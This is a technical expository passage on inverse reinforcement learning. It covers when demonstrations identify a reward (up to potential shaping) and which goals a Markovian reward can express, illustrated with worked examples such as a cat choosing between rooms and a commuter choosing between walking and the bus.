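In IRL the observer usually does know the environment, so there might be further rewards that happen to give the same policy in that environment alone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a soft-optimal agent with a reward r(s, a) there are none. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

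r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

Here λ is the weight on the entropy bonus (written σ earlier), and γ is below 1.

With weight λ, the soft-optimal policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Solving for r gives the formula with v = V, so every reward that produces π has this form.

Conversely, if r is defined by the formula from an arbitrary v, then r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Putting this into the soft value, λ log Σₐ exp(· / λ), gives v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the soft value recursion. Since the recursion has only one solution, v is the agent's soft value and π is its policy.

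Two rewards that come from the same policy with different choices v₁ and v₂ differ by potential shaping with Φ = v₂ − v₁, so the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. The reward has |S||A| unknown values, and the policy supplies |A| − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one value v(s) per state. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 unknowns and 48 independent probabilities, so 16 numbers are undetermined. One of the 16 is harmless, because a constant v only adds the same amount to every reward. An observer can at best recover the reward up to a constant.

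Economists reached this result first. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities in a dynamic discrete choice model differ by a potential.

Setting v = 0 gives the reward λ log π(a | s), and an agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead. So if an observer summarises behaviour in one environment as a stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability, some Markovian reward will always fit perfectly. This holds whatever produced the behaviour, so the fit is not evidence that the reward is Markovian.

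If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, its behaviour reveals even less about the reward. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, and any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

### A cat and two rooms

A cat moves between a cold room and a warm room. At each step it either stays or goes through the door. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The observer finds that the cat leaves the cold room 73% of the time and the warm room 27% of the time.

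There are four unknown rewards and two facts, so two numbers are left open. One is the harmless constant. The other is the difference in value between the rooms, d = v(warm) − v(cold). If staying in the cold room is worth 0, the formula gives these rewards:

| Choice | Frequency | Reward | d = 2 | d = 0 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, stay | 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold room, leave | 73% | 1 − d/2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
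| Warm room, stay | 73% | 1 + d/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Warm room, leave | 27% | d | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The cat behaves identically with d = 0, d = 2 and d = 4, but its rewards differ. With d = 2, the cat likes warmth and gets a reward of 2 for each step that it starts in the warm room, whatever it does there. With d = 0, warmth is worth nothing in itself, and the cat enjoys walking out of the cold room and sitting still in the warm one. With d = 4, leaving the warm room earns the highest reward, but the cat rarely leaves because it would lose access to later rewards.

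If the door is now jammed so that it doesn't open from the cold side, a cat in the cold room stays there whether it pushes the door or not. The warmth-loving cat has no reason to prefer either action, so it pushes the door 50% of the time. The cat that enjoys walking out still gets its point for pushing, so it pushes 73% of the time. In the warm room, the warmth-loving cat now stays 82% of the time, up from 73%, because it can't come back if it leaves. The other cat's behaviour there doesn't change.

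### A second environment or discount factor

The jammed door reveals d because it changes where an action leads without changing the reward for taking it. Cao and colleagues give a general condition for when a second environment is different enough. Suppose that two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same reward and the same λ, but face different transition probabilities, different discount factors, or both. Mark the second environment's quantities with a tilde, and look for functions w and w̃ of the state that satisfy

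w(s) − γ E[w(s′) | s, a] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′) | s, a] for every s and a

The left side is a change in the reward that does not affect behaviour in the first environment, and the right side is such a change for the second. A solution is therefore a reward change that affects behaviour in neither environment. If w or w̃ is constant in every solution, the pair is "value-distinguishing", and at most one reward (up to a constant) fits both policies. The jammed door meets this condition. Both actions in the cold room now have the same result, so the right side is the same for both actions. The left side must then also be the same for both, which requires w(cold) = w(warm).

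There may also be no reward that fits both policies. The observer then learns that some assumption is wrong, which they could never learn from a single environment. The false assumption might be that the two demonstrators want the same thing, that they are soft-optimal, or that their reward is Markovian.

Changing only the discount factor is sometimes enough. If the cat's discount factor changes from 0.5 to γ̃ while the door works normally, the log-odds of its favoured action in each room become 1 + (γ̃ − 0.5)d. At γ̃ = 0.9, the warmth-loving cat takes the favoured action 86% of the time, while the cat with d = 0 still takes it 73% of the time. But a new discount factor doesn't help if actions have no effect on the next state. If someone's choice of breakfast doesn't affect tomorrow's options, they will choose the same way however patient they are, and we can't tell from their choices whether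 they enjoy Mondays more than Tuesdays.

Environments that differ only slightly satisfy the condition but are of little practical use. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may then be ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. With γ̃ = 0.9, the observer needs about 50 choices to tell the warmth-loving cat from the one with d = 0 (the difference in their choice probabilities is then twice its standard error). With γ̃ = 0.51, the probabilities differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and the observer needs about 50,000 choices.

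A deadline can substitute for a second environment. On its last step, a cat has no future to consider, so its choice depends only on immediate rewards. The warmth-loving cat is indifferent on that step, while the cat with d = 0 takes its favoured action 73% of the time. For a deadline after T steps, Cao and colleagues assume that the reward is the same at every step and that the observer knows the reward for the final state. They prove that the observer can then recover the reward up to a constant under two conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state from its starting state in exactly T − 1 steps, and the vectors of expected discounted state visits, one for each action sequence, must include |S| linearly independent ones. If the agent can reach every state but fewer than |S| of the vectors are linearly independent, the ambiguity remains.

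### Restrictions on the reward

An observer with only one environment can reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. One common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Among the cat's possible rewards, only the one with d = 2 is the same for both actions in each room, so under this assumption, the cat likes warmth.

More generally, a state-only reward r(s) fits a policy if and only if some function v satisfies

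λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀])

for every state and action, where a₀ is any fixed action. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so many policies fit no state-only reward at all. If one does fit, it is unique up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action, in every state.

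With deterministic transitions, this becomes a condition about which states the agent can choose between. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Suppose every state is either a day state or a night state, and day and night alternate at each step. The agent never chooses between day and night, so no day state is linked to a night state. Adding 1 to every day reward and subtracting 1/γ from every night reward would not change the agent's behaviour.

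Adversarial IRL, the classifier method from the previous section, was designed to separate a state-only reward from a potential. Kang shows that in the ideal case its classifier recovers log π(a | s), which an observer could have estimated directly from the demonstrations. Recovering the reward from log π(a | s) requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, that the states be well connected and covered by the data, and that training reach its exact equilibrium.

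Economists more often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, usually at zero. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. With λ = 1 and an anchor action a_s worth zero, the soft value satisfies

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a_s] − log π(a_s | s)

This equation has a single solution, which determines every other reward. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which policies the model can represent. That is true in the original environment, but it can mislead when the environment changes. If an observer assumes that staying put is worth zero in both rooms, the cat's behaviour implies d = −2, with a reward of 2 for leaving the cold room and −2 for leaving the warm one. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, but they predict that the cat will push the jammed door 88% of the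 time, whereas a cat that likes warmth would push it 50% of the time.

The remaining option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ(s, a). *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to characterise several notions of identifiability for finite-horizon, soft-optimal agents. In the infinite-horizon case, Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that the policy determines the weights if and only if no combination c·φ(s, a) with c ≠ 0 can be written as γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. The policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, so it can determine at most that many weights, or 48 with 16 states and 4 actions.

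Sensible features can fail this test. Suppose the features for a driver include metres climbed and metres descended. On every route from home to work, the climb minus the descent equals the difference in altitude between the two places. A reward of +1 per metre climbed and −1 per metre descended is potential shaping, with altitude as the potential (and γ = 1). An observer of these trips can learn the sum of the two weights, but not whether the driver minds climbing more than descending.

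### Comparing sources of data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares demonstrations with other sources of evidence about a reward by what each would leave undetermined given unlimited data. It treats each source as a function from rewards to data. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if any two rewards that give the same data under f also give the same data under g.

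Letting the reward depend on the next state adds a kind of ambiguity called S′-redistribution. With a fair coin, a bet that pays 10 on heads and −10 on tails has the same expected reward as one that always pays nothing, so an agent treats the two alike. More generally, reward can be moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Adamczyk and colleagues state that any change which preserves a soft-optimal policy must be potential shaping, but when rewards depend on the next state, the change can also include S′-redistribution.

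The table lists five sources, from least to most ambiguous. In the comparisons, a person picks the trajectory with the higher return more often when the difference in return is larger, following the same exponential rule as a soft-optimal agent.

| Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in the starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
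| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ equal in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by a soft-optimal agent | All shaping; redistribution; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by a strictly optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much about the reward because a fragment can be a single transition, which a person can compare with doing nothing. Surprisingly, error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. If someone prefers one fragment 73% of the time, the exponential rule implies that the returns differ by 1 (with unit noise). If they prefer it every time, the observer learns which return is higher but not by how much. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues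 acknowledge that it would not hold for many other kinds of noise.

The framework also treats each use of a reward as a function of that reward. A data source is good enough for a use if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. Almost every source studied is good enough for computing an optimal policy in the original environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only a ranking. If we know only that someone prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, we can't infer whether they would give up a certain draw for an even chance of winning or losing.

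Combining two data sources always reduces the ambiguity about the reward if each source distinguishes some rewards that the other cannot. In a single environment, though, most sources leave similar ambiguities, which is another reason to collect data from several environments.

Transfer to a new environment is much harder. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give any expected reward to each state–action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. If the coin in the example becomes biased, a bet that was worth nothing on average could be worth any amount. This result applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. A reward r(s, a) leaves nothing to redistribute, but potential shaping still causes errors, as it did for the cat.

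### Rates with finite data

All of these results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Two recent papers study how quickly estimates improve with more data, but each estimates a different quantity.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward with the smallest mean square among all those that fit the demonstrator's policy. They take the mean over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits in the long run, and they don't try to recover the true reward. The chosen reward is unique, but it may not match what the demonstrator wants. For the cat, this method gives d = 0.4 whether the true value is 0, 2 or 4.

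Their method estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then computes the reward from it. The data are N consecutive steps of one long trajectory. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor and λ, that there are finitely many actions, and that the process forgets its starting point at a geometric rate. If the states fill a k-dimensional cube and the soft Q-function has smoothness b (b = 2 means roughly two bounded derivatives) and a bounded spread across actions, the mean squared error of the reward falls like

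N^(−2b / (2b + k))

up to logarithmic factors. With b = 2 and four dimensions, this is N^(−1/2), so halving the squared error takes about four times the data. With twelve dimensions it takes sixteen times. They also prove that no method can beat this rate, even one that knows the potential, provided that the transition densities are bounded above and away from zero. The upper bound is for an exact calculation that uses the true transition probabilities. When the observer has to estimate those from the trajectory too, further error terms appear.

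Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper on fast rates estimates the weights θ of a linear reward from n independent episodes of fixed length. It assumes bounded features and a version of the identifiability condition for linear features. Once n is large enough, the squared error in θ falls like 1/n, as does the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the model's, which is the part that better weights could have removed. Earlier bounds on this excess fell only like 1/√n, and earlier guarantees for the weights required the data to cover every state, which the new ones don't. In deterministic environments where the model is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

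The error in θ is weighted by how strongly each combination of weights affects behaviour. If the driver's routes all have nearly the same total climb, the estimated weight on climbing can be far off while the weighted error is small. This has little effect on predictions for trips between the same two places, but it could have a large effect in a hillier town.

The guarantee also covers misspecification. If no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, the estimate converges at the same rate to the weights that come closest, so fast convergence doesn't show that the reward is of the right kind. In the two-step example, demonstrators who always switch take A exactly once per episode, so a single demonstration is enough to give θ = 0, the reward of an agent that has no preference between actions.

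## Which goals can be written as a Markovian reward?

We can't tell from stationary behaviour in a single environment whether the demonstrator's goal is Markovian. We could tell if we knew all of their preferences, including those between outcomes that never occur, because decision theory gives exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can represent a set of preferences. These conditions are the main argument for the Markov assumption, and they also show which goals it excludes.

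### From preferences to rewards

The argument begins with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to gambles between histories.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin-flip between A and C to the same coin-flip between B and C.
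- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms give every history a utility, but they do not require the utilities of different histories to be related. A Markovian reward needs another axiom about how the past affects preferences about the future.

The simplest condition is the memorylessness axiom in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). For any history τ and any gambles L and M about what happens next, the axiom requires that τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M exactly when L is at least as good as M. For example, someone who would rather see a film than go for a walk must have the same preference whatever they did that afternoon, unless the state records what they did.

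A short argument turns this axiom into a reward. Take a single step t. Putting t in front of every future leaves the person's preferences between futures unchanged. Two von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that represent the same preferences can differ only in scale and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So there is a number r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that, for every future τ,

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

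Two numbers per step now describe all the person's preferences: a Markovian reward and a discount factor that can differ from step to step.

Setting every m(t) to 1 gives the plain sum of rewards, which requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Memorylessness already prevents the past from changing which future is better, and additivity also prevents it from changing how much the future matters. Someone who cares half as much about everything after a lottery win can therefore satisfy memorylessness but not additivity. Path-obliviousness is stronger still and requires that only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating. The utility of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state). This is the formula for potential shaping with γ = 1, except that φ can differ between final states and so can affect behaviour.

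Bowling and colleagues build the discount into the axiom itself. Suppose A is a holiday, B is a week of work and t is a day of waiting. Consider two bets on a fair coin. In one, heads means waiting a day and then going on holiday, and tails means starting work at once. In the other, heads means waiting a day and then starting work, and tails means going on holiday at once. Someone who doesn't discount should be indifferent between the bets, because the only difference is which of the two the wait delays. For someone who does discount, a biased coin restores the indifference. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these gambles are equally good:

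- t·A with probability 1 / (1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1 / (1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

In terms of utilities, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)], so the step t shrinks the difference in utility between any two futures by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h) for some Markovian reward r. They have also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Letting γ(t) be any positive number gives memorylessness, and fixing it at 1 gives additivity.

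We can calculate the reward r(t) and discount γ(t) from the preferences. If doing nothing has utility 0, then r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t) / u(t) − 1. For example, a step worth 10 when taken once and 19 when taken twice in a row has a discount of 0.9. Some goals don't fit this form. A driver who enjoys one scenic stretch and gets nothing from a second has u(t·t) = u(t), so γ(t) = 0. With that discount, nothing after the first scenic stretch would matter to the driver, but the driver still cares about getting home.

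### The discount need not be constant

None of these axioms requires the same discount at every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already reached a similar conclusion by starting from preferences between pairs of a state and a policy. Pitis uses these pairs because a history leaves out risks that came to nothing. For example, if one driver overtakes on a blind bend and another drives carefully, and both get home safely, it is unclear whether we should compare the outcomes or the driving.

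Pitis assumes that preferences don't depend on the time or the history. The main further axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences between plans for tomorrow to match the preferences held tomorrow. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and some technical conditions, these assumptions give a reward R(s, a) and a discount Γ(s, a) for each state and action. The discount can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future still counts for less and less.

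A constant discount can't represent the following values for a walker on a cliff. Three endless parallel paths run along the cliff, and the walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if the walker does it at once and 70 if the walker first takes one more step along the middle path. From the high path, going down to the low path as fast as possible is worth 70, or 60 if the walker first takes one more step along the high path.

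With γ = 0.9, each step along the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. By the same calculation, staying on the high path forever is worth −30. The reward therefore ranks the middle path above the high one, the opposite of the walker's preference. As Pitis notes, every constant γ below 1 causes this reversal. A varying discount avoids it, since a reward of 0 with a discount of 0.875 on the middle path and a reward of 25 with a discount of 0.5 on the high path reproduce all the values.

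Most IRL methods fix γ in advance. Pitis suggests inferring the discounts along with the rewards, but this makes both harder to identify. With 16 states and 4 actions, there would be 128 unknowns, but one policy would supply only 48 independent probabilities.

### Do people have such preferences?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with the dynamics. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, they find it reasonable that the same should hold for comparing futures. The coffee robot is a counterexample, because its state is sufficient for prediction but omits the earlier order, which determines whether a delivery has value.

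The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are also open to dispute. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can only encode goals that are comparable and commensurable. The completeness axiom requires a person to either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them, but someone who can't rank justice against mercy may not think they are equally good.

Psychologists have also found many ways in which people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges from pursuing it. This is a good reply for a designer who writes down a goal for a machine, but it is less helpful in IRL, where the behaviour is the evidence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that IRL may produce inadequate results unless the agent's preferences satisfy additivity as well as the other four axioms.

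### Sets and orderings of policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from tasks instead of axioms. Someone has a task in mind for a learning agent and wants a Markovian reward that conveys it. The task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal and better than every other policy
- a partial ordering of policies, which might call some good and some bad and leave the rest unranked
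- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

The policies are deterministic and stationary, and the discount factor is part of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that each form includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

Their main counterexample works for all three forms. We can picture a commuter who travels between home and work on foot or by bus. The commuter wants to walk one way and take the bus the other, and doesn't mind which way is which. Let a_walk and a_bus be the rewards for the trip to work, and b_walk and b_bus the rewards for the trip home.

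| To work | Home | Return per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Bus | a_walk + γ b_bus | Yes |
| Bus | Walk | a_bus + γ b_walk | Yes |
| Walk | Walk | a_walk + γ b_walk | No |
| Bus | Bus | a_bus + γ b_bus | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a_walk + a_bus + γ(b_walk + b_bus), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. This task has the same structure as the switching reward from the two-step example, with two places instead of two steps. "Always move in the same direction" can't be written as a Markovian reward on a grid for a similar reason.

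More tasks can be expressed if the acceptable policies only need higher returns than the others, not returns equal to each other. For a commuter who accepts anything except taking the bus both ways, a reward of 1 for walking and 0 for the bus works. But if the three acceptable policies must have exactly equal returns, the sums in the table imply that taking the bus both ways must have the same return too.

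To decide whether a task is expressible, Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It applies because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by the policy's occupancies, and the occupancies don't depend on the reward. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm has three steps:

1. List every policy outside the set that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. These are the neighbours.
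2. Compute the occupancies of the acceptable policies and their neighbours.
3. Search for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and every neighbour a lower one.

If the search fails, no Markovian reward expresses the task. The search doesn't need to check policies beyond the neighbours, because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving the value with each change. Any such path into or out of the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour, and under any reward the search finds, every neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy. The optimal policies must therefore be inside the set, and every policy outside it must be worse. An environment with 4 states and 3 actions has 81 deterministic policies, but each has only 8 neighbours.

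The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task, although a full ordering of policies can itself be exponentially long. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case.

Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. In nearly every environment, some of the sets could not be expressed by a Markovian reward, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not isolated exceptions, but people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such goals are in practice. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the result as a limitation of Markovian rewards for representing goals.

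### Several objectives

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a stricter standard, requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, including stochastic ones. Suppose an agent ranks policies by some rule that trades off their expected returns under several Markovian rewards R₁, …, R_k. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does.

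The proof relies on expected returns being linear in occupancies. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal values. A linear function that is constant wherever k other linear functions are all constant must be a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant. The technical part of the proof shows that the possible occupancies fill enough of the space for this algebra to apply.

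For example, suppose a charity has ten tonnes of food for two villages and wants to maximise the smaller of their expected shares. If it sends every delivery to the same village, the smaller share is 0. If it picks a village with equal probability for each delivery, both expected shares are 5 tonnes. The charity therefore prefers the random policy to either fixed policy. Under a Markovian reward, the random policy's value is the average of the two fixed policies' values, so it can't be higher than both.

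The theorem also excludes rules that count how many targets a policy meets, or that put one objective strictly before another, except in degenerate cases. Strict priority is natural for safety. Suppose any chance of a catastrophe makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Then no gamble between the best safe outcome and the catastrophe is as good as a mediocre safe outcome, which violates continuity.

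*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom and derives a two-component reward for goals that put avoiding catastrophe first. The agent compares policies by their probability of catastrophe, and by ordinary reward only if they are equally safe. The reward is still Markovian because the theory keeps a form of memorylessness, reworded to allow events that end the episode. Some goals that a single Markovian reward cannot express therefore need only a second component, and the reward does not have to depend on history.

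### Functions of the return

A risk-averse person may care about the square root of their winnings instead of the winnings themselves. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can produce the square root of the original return, because if two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant (an affine transformation).

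Suppose that γ = 0.5, each step pays either €1 or nothing, and the new reward's discounted return must be the square root of the original return. Getting €1 at every step has an original return of 2, so the new reward for a €1 step must be √2/2, or about 0.71. The new reward for a step that pays nothing must be 0, because never being paid has an original return of 0. Getting €1 at the first step and nothing afterwards then has a new return of about 0.71, but its original return is 1, so its new return should be √1 = 1.

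The general proof uses similar ties. When γ is at least 0.5, a sequence of two kinds of step can produce any discounted mixture of them, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. Repeating a step of intermediate value therefore gives the same return as some sequence of the best and worst steps. The new reward must preserve this tie, which fixes its value for the intermediate step.

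Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a condition on γ, but a counterexample shows that it does. With γ = 0.1, replacing rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with 0, 0.3 and 1 preserves the order of trajectories, even though the change is not affine. Later steps count for so little that the first difference between two trajectories always decides which is better. The condition matters little in practice, since γ is usually 0.9 or more.

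A more important exception is a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. The proof compares all sequences of states and actions, including ones that the environment doesn't allow. In a tree, the state reveals the whole history, including the winnings so far, so a Markovian reward can produce any function of the original return. Text generation has this shape if the state is all the text so far. Skalse and Abate consider the exception minor because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not work in another one. An observer in IRL usually knows the environment, so only their second objection matters much here.

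The theorem also assumes a constant discount. Suppose that the original rewards are undiscounted and a person maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−G), where G is total winnings. This is a standard risk-averse utility. If a step pays x and the rest of the episode has utility u, the total utility is

(1 − exp(−x)) + exp(−x) u

This has the form that memorylessness requires, with a reward of 1 − exp(−x) and a discount of exp(−x). After winning 1, the person multiplies the value of everything later by about 0.37. The goal can be written as a Markovian reward, but only if the discount can depend on the step.

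### What remains possible

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and represent them with a reward that depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. In any one environment the transition probabilities are fixed, so an ordinary Markovian reward can express the same task. But no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment, unless the dependence on transition probabilities makes no difference to the ranking of policies.

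The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Suppose a robot should lose a point for entering a storeroom if the door locks behind it, and nothing otherwise. An ordinary reward for entering the storeroom has the same value in a building where the door locks and in one where it doesn't. A history-dependent reward doesn't help, because the robot may have had the same history in both buildings before it reached the door. A reward inferred from perfect demonstrations in one building could therefore be wrong in another.

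Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with tasks that don't depend on what remains possible. Some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but no single reward expresses the task in all of them.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Skalse and Abate's result on weighted sums assumes that all the objectives share a discount factor. Without this assumption, even a plain sum of Markovian objectives can fail to be Markovian. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

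| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates each day, it will choose to play every time and end up with the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

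Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and are indifferent between two options whenever all the individual preferences are. The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, by a theorem of John Harsanyi. Suppose two plans for tomorrow are equally good for play but differ by D for work. Their combined values differ by w_work D tomorrow and by γ_work w_work D today, because the plans differ only for work, which is discounted by γ_work. The combined discount factor must therefore be γ_work. The same argument with two plans that differ only for play shows that it must be γ_play, so the two discount factors must be equal.

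The agent can avoid this problem by letting the weights change over time. Suppose the weight today is 0.5 on play and 0.3 on work. If the weight on play halves each day and the weight on work falls by 10%, tomorrow's weights will be 0.25 on play and 0.27 on work, so work will matter more. The combined reward then depends on the past, unless the state includes the current weights.

The agent that keeps procrastinating never carries out the best plan, but its policy is stationary, so an observer can fit its behavior perfectly with a Markovian reward for play. The agent that does carry out the best plan plays once and then works forever in what looks to the observer like the same state, and no stationary policy does that.

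### The axiom behind each counterexample

Each counterexample violates a condition of the axiomatic theorems. Where the table gives memorylessness, the goal also violates temporal γ-indifference.

| Goal | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Delivering coffee only if someone ordered it | Memorylessness |
| Walking one way and taking the bus the other | Memorylessness |
| Maximising the square root of winnings | Memorylessness |
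| Work and play with different discount factors | Memorylessness if the agent keeps to its plan, dynamic consistency if it doesn't |
| Helping the worse-off village | Independence |
| Earning as much as possible within an average fuel budget | Independence and continuity |
| Putting safety before everything else | Continuity |
| Acting a certain way in a state that the agent never reaches | The assumption that only the resulting histories matter |
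| Being able to return to the start | The assumption that only the resulting histories matter |

The fuel budget is an example of the constrained problems that Bowling and colleagues analyse. A taxi firm that may use at most 10 litres a day on average must prefer plan A, which earns 1 and uses 10 litres, to plan B, which earns 5 and uses 12. If the firm instead mixes each plan equally with staying in the garage, both mixtures are within the budget and the one with B earns more. The firm's preference then reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

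The table shows that adding memory to the state makes only some of these goals expressible as a Markovian reward. The coffee goal becomes Markovian when the state includes the earlier order, but the charity's preferences violate independence however much memory the state includes.

Some goals violate more than one condition. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance, which they say violates temporal γ-indifference. A variance penalty can also violate independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but a fair coin-flip between them has a value of 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than either. Recording past rewards in the state can reproduce the agent's best policy in their example, but it doesn't make these preferences obey the axioms.

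### What counts as expressing a goal

These impossibility results depend on how much a reward has to express. If a goal is just a deterministic, stationary policy, a Markovian reward can always express it by rewarding only the action the policy takes in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point this out, as do Skalse and Abate.

Skalse and Abate show that a Markovian reward can make a given set of policies the optimal ones only if the set contains all the policies that stick to some list of permitted actions for each state, and no others. The commuter's goal does not meet this condition, because permitting both ways of travelling in each direction also permits walking both ways. Nor can a reward make "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy, since always playing the same move would be optimal too. With a constant reward, however, a soft-optimal agent chooses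 all three equally often, and no other policy does as well by its objective.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to capture the full order of policies because agents rarely find the best one in a complicated environment. When an agent settles for a worse policy, its reward should still favor the better of the remaining options. For the walker on the cliff, Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, some Markovian reward gives the walker's best policy and its exact value in every state. But an agent that trains on this reward and never learns to jump from the middle path to the low one may leave the high path and stay on the middle one, which the walker likes least.

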